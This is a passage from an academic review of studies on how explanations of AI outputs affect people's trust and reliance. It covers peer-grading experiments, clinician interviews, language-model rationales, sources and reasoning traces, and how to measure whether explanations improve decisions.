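Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested whether explanations restore trust after people receive a lower grade than they expected. The 103 participants, who were taking an online course, had each written an essay, graded it themselves and had it graded by other students. An algorithm combined the other students' grades into a final grade, adjusting for graders who were harsh, lenient or inaccurate. Kizilcec counted a student's expectations as violated if the final grade was more than two points below the student's own.

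Students received one of three versions of the result at random. Students who got the brief version learned only that the grade came from their peers. The procedural version explained that the algorithm adjusted grades for the graders' bias and accuracy. The full version also showed the individual grades and how the algorithm had changed them. Students then answered four questions, which Kizilcec averaged into a trust score from 0 to 6.

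| Version | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Procedural | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Full | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed students trusted the grading significantly less than the others did with either the brief or the full version, but there was no gap with the procedural version. Kizilcec concluded that some explanation restores trust when people's expectations are violated, but that too much undermines it again.

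The gap disappeared because disappointed students trusted the grading more with the procedural version than with the brief one, by 0.70 points on average, and students who got about what they expected trusted it less, by 0.48 points. Kizilcec tested the gaps within each version rather than comparing disappointed students across versions. If we assume that about half the students who saw each version were disappointed, a rough comparison gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the rise in their trust from the brief to the procedural version and about 0.03 for the drop from the procedural to the full version. The evidence that the full version lowered their trust is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that the procedural version raised it.

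One of the four questions in the trust score was how well students understood how their grade was calculated. Students rated their understanding lower with the full version than with the procedural one, so showing more of the calculation made it seem less explainable to them. Kizilcec suggests that the additional information confused students or drew their attention back to a result they considered unfair.

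The procedural explanation also gave students a reason to consider the grading fair, because it said that the algorithm corrected for harsh graders. People may accept a bad result from a fair procedure, even though such a procedure can still give an essay the wrong grade. The students had no decision to make, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would lead people to follow a surprising output.

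In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) observed university students' reliance on an automated aid in three studies. The students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with the aid's help, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. This explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

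Explaining why an aid errs can justify relying on it more if the explanation helps people recognise the errors. Someone who knows that an aid fails on slides with heavy shadows can check those slides more carefully. But if the user can't tell which slides are affected, the explanation may only make errors seem more excusable.

### The explanations people want after a surprise

Miller's account of explanation suggests that if users ask why a model produced one output instead of the one they expected, a good explanation should mention the expected output. Riveiro and Thill tested this idea in two papers about text classifiers.

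If a classifier labels an article about a football club's debts as "sport" when the reader expected "business", several types of explanation are possible. A factual explanation gives the features of the input that led to the output, such as the words "club" and "stadium". A counterfactual explanation could be that the label would have been "business" without those words. A mechanistic explanation describes how the system works, for example that it compares the words in an article with those typical of each topic.

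Riveiro and Thill (2021) expected factual explanations to suit correct predictions and counterfactuals to suit incorrect ones. In *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, Riveiro (2024) reports that the hypothesis about factual explanations held but the one about counterfactuals did not. The counterfactual hypothesis concerned predictions that were both wrong and unexpected. A counterfactual may be more useful when the model is right and the user is mistaken.

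In the second paper, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (2022), Riveiro and Thill asked people directly which explanation they would prefer in various scenarios. When the output matched their expectations, most people wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted a factual one. When it did not, people who chose from a list agreed less about what they wanted. Another 55 people, who answered in their own words, slightly favoured mechanistic explanations.

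People were more interested in explanations when the output was unexpected, which supports part of the claim about surprising outputs. But the results do not support a rule that surprised users need counterfactuals. Riveiro speculates that people may first want to learn how a system works and find counterfactuals more useful once they know the basics. The results may also depend on how the researchers asked the question, since the two groups gave different answers.

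The explanations people chose might not help them make better decisions, because someone who knows how a text classifier works in general may still be unable to tell whether it labelled a particular article correctly.

### Surprising outputs and surprising reasons

An explanation can surprise the user even when the output does not. The model that Ribeiro and colleagues trained was right about eight of the ten photographs, so most of its outputs gave students no cause for concern. But its correct predictions were based on the snow in the photographs, and an explanation of a correct prediction could reveal this problem as clearly as an explanation of a mistake. If people had asked for explanations only when they disagreed with the model, they might have taken much longer to notice the problem.

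Conversely, an explanation may make a wrong output easier to forgive. In another example from the same paper, an image recognition network's top answer for a picture of a Labrador with an acoustic guitar was "electric guitar". The explanation highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this should increase trust in the network because the mistake was not unreasonable, but they did not test this with users.

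The table shows the four possible combinations, using the model that predicts pneumonia.

| | Reasons match the doctor's | Reasons do not match the doctor's |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected output** | The doctor has little cause to check further. | The model may be right by luck, for example because of a scanner label. |
| **Unexpected output** | The doctor may have missed or underweighted something. | The model may be wrong, or it may have found something the doctor does not know about. |

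People often judge a model by whether its reasons resemble their own. In a 2019 experiment with an image classifier, Nourani and colleagues found that participants underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations did not make sense to them. The system's actual accuracy during use did not account for the underestimate.

Comparing reasons is a sensible check when the user's own reasoning is sound. The students who rejected the wolf classifier knew that snow does not make a dog a wolf. But a surprising output may mean that the user's reasoning is wrong, and then using that reasoning to judge the model is circular. If the doctor missed a symptom on the second page of the notes, an explanation that cites it will probably change the doctor's mind, because the doctor already knows that it is a sign of pneumonia. If the doctor read about the symptom but wrongly believes it is unrelated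 to pneumonia, the same explanation will look like evidence of a bad model.

Explanations should therefore correct oversights more easily than mistaken beliefs. To correct a mistaken belief, the doctor would need evidence from outside the explanation, such as research on the symptom or a record of how often the model is right when it cites that symptom.

### When clinicians say they want explanations

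Two interview studies from 2026 asked clinicians about cases where a model contradicts what they expected. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. The participants tried a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of viral failure, which is when treatment no longer keeps the virus suppressed. The prototype used LIME to show which features had influenced the prediction.

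Wu and colleagues conclude that clinicians find explanations unnecessary when the prediction matches their own judgement and essential when it does not. One participant would look at the explanation "if my feeling does not agree with the AI generator" but probably not otherwise.

A calculation suggests that this habit can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right about 85% of patients and make their mistakes independently. They will agree about 74.5% of patients, and only 3% of those shared answers will be wrong. When they disagree, as they will about the other 25.5%, each will be right half the time. A doctor with limited time should therefore spend it on the disagreements.

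This fails if the doctor and the model tend to make the same mistakes. A model trained on doctors' past diagnoses may have learned their errors, and nobody would ask for an explanation when the doctor and the model agreed on a wrong diagnosis. A model can also agree with the user for most of a trial and then fail, as the wolf classifier could in a place without snow.

Other clinicians in the study wanted explanations to help them decide what to act on. One already knew how to assess risk from a patient's viral load and wanted "something to intervene on". Another said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, that would be the problem to fix first. Such an explanation could be useful even if the doctor expected the prediction.

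LIME's scores describe the model, not what would happen to a patient if someone changed a feature. For example, missed appointments could raise the predicted risk because they are a sign of some other problem, such as depression. Arranging transport would then do little good. Feature attributions therefore can't show clinicians which treatment would help.

The evidence about disagreement is also limited. Wu and colleagues showed clinicians a static mock-up with three hypothetical patients and illustrative risk levels rather than live predictions. The clinicians described what they would do if the system contradicted them, which may differ from what they would do in a busy clinic. The quotation about wanting an explanation after a disagreement comes from one person.

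In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) studied surprising reasons for a prediction rather than surprising predictions. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours in advance. Participants saw two cases, each explained by two methods. Each explanation listed the three factors that had supposedly contributed most to the prediction.

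In the first case, one method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm, while none of the other method's three factors matched it. In the second case, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The tool's prediction was correct in both cases.

The disagreements between methods did not worry the clinicians much, as long as the prediction was accurate. Three pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same clinical decision. Six indicated that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because staff would still have to find out what was wrong with the patient.

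This is a sensible way to respond to an alert that only prompts someone to examine a patient, since a false alarm takes only some staff time. It would be riskier if the explanation determined the treatment, because a wrong explanation of a correct alarm could lead staff to treat the wrong problem.

Twelve of the 14 clinicians mentioned trusting a tool more when it fits their own way of thinking. One doctor preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". A hospital that used such preferences to choose an explanation method would select the one that agreed best with its doctors, which might not be the one that best described the model. Even a match with the vital sign that triggered the alarm doesn't show that an explanation describes the model accurately, because the model could have predicted the alarm from other signs.

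Rahman and colleagues used only correct predictions, and they recommend that researchers also study plausible predictions that conflict with what clinicians expect. We cannot tell from their results how clinicians would respond to two conflicting explanations of an output they already doubted. A doctor in that position might choose the explanation that made the output easier to dismiss.

### How to test the claim directly

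Kizilcec's experiment came closest to testing the claim, because it randomly assigned students to explanations and measured whether the result matched their expectations. But it measured trust rather than decisions, and disappointed students may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their trust. For example, students who overrated their own essays may have been more inclined to blame the grading.

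In a more direct experiment, doctors would first give a diagnosis, then be randomly assigned to see an output that agreed or disagreed with it, with or without an explanation. The researchers would need to include correct and incorrect outputs among both the agreements and the disagreements, using the same patients where possible. Otherwise the disagreements would mostly involve patients who are hard to diagnose, and the researchers could not separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of difficulty.

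When the model's output agrees with the doctor's diagnosis, the doctor has little reason to change it, so the researchers should also ask how confident the doctor is before and after seeing the output. An explanation would be valuable if it made doctors doubt a wrong diagnosis that the model shared, even if few changed their answer immediately.

When a model's output contradicts what users expected, researchers could use Schemmer and colleagues' rates for how often people switch to the model's answer when it is right and how often they keep their own answer when the model is wrong. Explanations that help people judge surprising outputs should raise the first rate without lowering the second. The experiment should also include unfaithful explanations, which sound sensible but don't reflect how the model reached its output.

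## Explanations written by language models

A doctor who asks a chatbot whether a patient needs heart tests usually gets reasons along with the answer. The large language model behind the chatbot writes this explanation itself, in fluent prose, and the doctor can ask for a simpler version or dispute a point. With a heart disease classifier, a separate method such as SHAP calculates the explanation from the classifier's behaviour.

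Explanations written by language models are often about the subject rather than the model. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, count any supporting details for an answer as an explanation, whether or not they describe how the model arrived at it. For example, a chatbot might support a diagnosis of heart disease by writing that chest pain on exertion often indicates it. This tells a doctor something true about medicine, but the patient's chest pain may have had no influence on the chatbot's answer.

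A language model can explain an answer with a rationale, a reasoning trace or a citation. A rationale comes after the answer and gives reasons for it, while a reasoning trace is the series of steps the model writes before answering. Developers train models to produce traces that lead to correct answers, whether or not the traces are easy to read, and the largest companies show users a summary instead of the full trace. A citation points to a source outside the model, so a user can check the answer without knowing how the model works.

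### Longer explanations and users' confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The questions were trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, but did not show it to participants.

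People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was scored by how often a randomly chosen right answer was rated more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read ordinary explanations scored about 0.59. The explanations therefore left out much of the information about likely mistakes that the models' probabilities contained.

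In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long ones typically had between 64 and 115 words, and the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but were no better at judging the answers, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

Wording also had a strong effect on people's confidence, which fell when an explanation began with "I am not sure". The researchers therefore simulated a system that used such phrases only when the model's own probability was low. People's estimates then matched the model's accuracy more closely. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Knowing that an answer is doubtful can be more useful to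 someone who is able to check it, such as a doctor who can order a test.

The researchers chose questions on which the models had widely varying levels of confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to a more accurate chatbot had reason to expect better, which may explain some of their overconfidence, but not why they struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now old, but the effect of length depends on readers as well as models, so more accurate models may not remove it.

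### Explanations compared with sources

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question they saw a response from a fictional language model, which was wrong half the time. The response came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well the response justified its answer.

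| Response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Rating when right | Rating when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Explanations made people agree more with both the model's right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Across both kinds of answer, participants got 44.5% of questions right when shown the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both. These figures are low because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, where the wrong answer often sounds more plausible.

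Without sources, people rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones. The ratings showed that people liked having an explanation but could not help anyone spot a wrong answer.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open any. More careful people may have been more likely to open a source, so opening it may not account for the whole difference. The links were real and relevant, but *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites evidence that users tend to trust text with references even when the references are fabricated or irrelevant.

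Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were internally inconsistent. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it then gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Some of this difference could be due to the three questions themselves. If contradictions help people notice errors, a model's remaining errors could become harder to catch as its explanations become more coherent.

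### Fact-checking with the evidence on screen

The user study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* measured trust and behaviour. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims with an AI's help. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on without leaving the page.

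One group saw explanations that argued for the verdict. Another saw explanations of which parts of the evidence made the AI more or less certain. The control group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage, which the other groups also saw.

Participants used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often they used the verdicts, how much they trusted the AI or how confident they were. But they rated arguments (3.88 out of 5 on average) and accounts of uncertainty (3.80) as more helpful than the restatement (3.32). From these ratings alone, a designer might wrongly conclude that the explanations had changed people's decisions.

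Explanations reduced how much people read. In the control group, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. People who trusted the AI more also reported using the explanations more often and the evidence less often, but these correlations were weak (0.26 and −0.29).

Participants rated explanations as more useful when the AI was right (5.30 out of 7) than when it was wrong (4.56). They were probably rating the text partly by whether they accepted the verdict, because the gap was at least as large in the control group (5.16 compared with 4.24), which had no reasons to assess. The gap is therefore not enough to show that participants could recognise good explanations.

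Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence can prevent explanations from causing overreliance. Their results are consistent with this, but they could not test it because every participant had access to the evidence. Their participants could also choose to do more research, while those in Kim and colleagues' experiment had to commit to an answer.

### How people read reasoning traces

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 with summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and short traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. Each of 100 participants rated five examples of one of the four types.

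The original traces had the lowest ratings and took the most mental effort. On a five-point scale, the typical rating for "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion" was 3.46 for the original traces, 4.28 for later explanations, 4.54 for summaries and 4.84 for the assembled traces. Yet when the researchers trained four smaller models on each type of text, three performed best after training on the original traces.

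Bhambri and colleagues also asked people to rate the "faithfulness" of reasoning traces, using two items about missing steps and consistency with the facts in the question. People can judge both without knowing anything about the model's computation, so high ratings do not show that a trace accurately reflects that computation.

Other evidence gives reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) notes that researchers can delete or rewrite many sentences in a reasoning trace with little effect on the model's accuracy. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that the measured influence of one step on another did not match the connections the text suggests. Tests of faithfulness can also conflict. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, training models to do better on one test made them do worse on another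 in 8 of 12 cases.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers could tell which earlier sentences in a model's reasoning text affected a later one. They deleted one sentence at a time from reasoning texts for simple maths problems and recorded whether the model then wrote a later sentence differently. For each of 50 later sentences, 80 participants chose which of four earlier sentences had affected it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The most popular answer to each question was right only 40% of the time.

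In one trace, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". The correct answer was the filler sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although another option gave the length of the sprint. The original problem also gave the length, so the model could still use it after the researchers deleted that option. The test shows that people are bad at guessing which sentences influence the rest of a trace, but not that the model ignored the facts they considered important.

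### Whether reasoning traces improve decisions

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how people judge a model's answers when they cannot check them themselves. Five groups of 25 high school graduates judged answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems, and half of the answers were wrong. After each problem, participants who saw an explanation rated whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

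| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |

People found the argument for the answer most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it, even though another model had written the argument afterwards. They found the trace least helpful, although it was the only text in the table that the AI had produced while working out its answer.

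Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. The table supports only part of this conclusion for traces, because people accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. The groups were also small, with about 100 judgements behind each acceptance rate, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The increase of 15 points in accepted right answers is about twice the standard error, but the drop from 54% to 47% with arguments for and against could easily be due to chance.

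People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not. We calculate from the reported error rates that the model was right about 55% of the time when people found the trace helpful and 44% when they did not. A trace that seemed helpful was therefore only weak evidence that the answer was right, but people treated it as strong evidence.

Traces can also lead people to neglect information that they have and the model lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to decide whether to hire job candidates. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI had the same information. For the next 20, participants also saw a personality rating, and the researchers told them that the AI did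 not have it.

With this extra information, people's final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw longer reasoning. The personality rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with longer reasoning.

Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning made people underuse what they knew. The higher agreement supports this, but the smaller improvements may have another cause. Reasoning had slightly increased accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was usually a good idea, so the groups that saw it had less room to improve. The reasoning was also an edited version of the model's trace and may have been easier to follow than the original.

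### Which measures still work

Measures of reliance used with classifiers, such as Schemmer and colleagues' two rates, also work for language models if the question has a right answer. They are harder to use for an essay or a treatment plan, because a user may accept some sentences and reject others. Researchers would have to divide the text into separate claims and record what the user did with each one.

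Trust questionnaires still make sense for chatbots because most of the items are about the system rather than an explanation. But a chatbot answers questions on many subjects, so a single score may combine justified trust in its arithmetic with unjustified trust in its legal advice.

Forward simulation, in which participants predict a model's output, is much harder with language models than with classifiers. A participant can predict whether a classifier will flag a patient but can't be expected to predict a paragraph word for word, so researchers would have to decide which differences between the predicted and actual text matter. Language models can also give different answers to the same question. If a chatbot recommends heart tests in 70% of repeated runs, even a doctor who understands it perfectly can predict a single run correctly only 70% of the time.

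Researchers can make the task smaller, as Levy and colleagues did by asking about the influence of one sentence on another. This is close to asking how a change in input would affect a classifier. Steyvers and colleagues had participants estimate whether an answer was right, which is useful but measures something else. Someone who spots a wrong answer may simply know the subject, whereas correctly predicting a model's wrong answer in forward simulation shows understanding of the model.

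Satisfaction scales are usually designed for people who all rate the same explanation. A user who can ask for more detail will interpret "has sufficient detail" differently from one who cannot, and two users of the same chatbot may be rating different conversations. Researchers can save the conversations and ask users about particular replies as well as the whole exchange. Wijekoon and colleagues' questionnaire is designed for such conversations and avoids part of the problem.

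Questionnaire items about understanding also need more precise wording. A person who reads a language model's explanation of its answer about Brazil's population may agree with "I understand the explanation" because it made the answer clear, while knowing nothing about how the model produced that answer. Researchers should ask separately whether users understand why the answer is right and whether they understand how the system reached it.

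### What users gain from asking questions

Miller's view of explanation as a conversation suggests that language models could explain better than a fixed chart. A doctor can ask a chatbot why it did not suggest a different diagnosis, or what a term means, and get an answer. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, argue that explanations should cover a whole conversation because assumptions and evidence are spread across many messages. Their prototype lets users inspect earlier reasoning, and they propose also letting users challenge and revise it.

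*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) divides a model's reasoning trace into steps, each containing the information needed to check it. If a user corrects a step, the model keeps the earlier steps and writes a new solution from that point. Users rated this format more useful and easier to use than an ordinary trace, but these ratings do not show whether they caught more errors.

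The best evidence that dialogue improves understanding comes from Xuan and colleagues' Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that made people much better at recognising what they could not learn from an explanation. However, it explained a separate credit model, whereas a general chatbot that has to justify its own answer may only produce more text supporting that answer.

Conversation can also make a system seem better without improving its answers. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), chatbots displayed short "thinking" messages before replying to people seeking help. Messages about expertise made a chatbot seem competent and trustworthy, while emotionally supportive ones made it seem warm. People found a chatbot without any messages less engaging and thought it was making little effort.

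People may also need feedback to tell from a conversation whether an assistant is reliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants discussed questions with an assistant but never learned the right answers, and its earlier helpfulness had no effect on how persuasive it was.

Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each, sending as many messages as they liked. The participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. In 47 repeated attempts, confidence rose 19 times and fell 8 times, but people changed their answer only 3 times. All three changes were from wrong to right, and in two of them ChatGPT had corrected its own answer.

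The study was too small to show that follow-up questions do not help, and some participants found errors by repeatedly asking about the same fact. Across both rounds, participants gave the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source.
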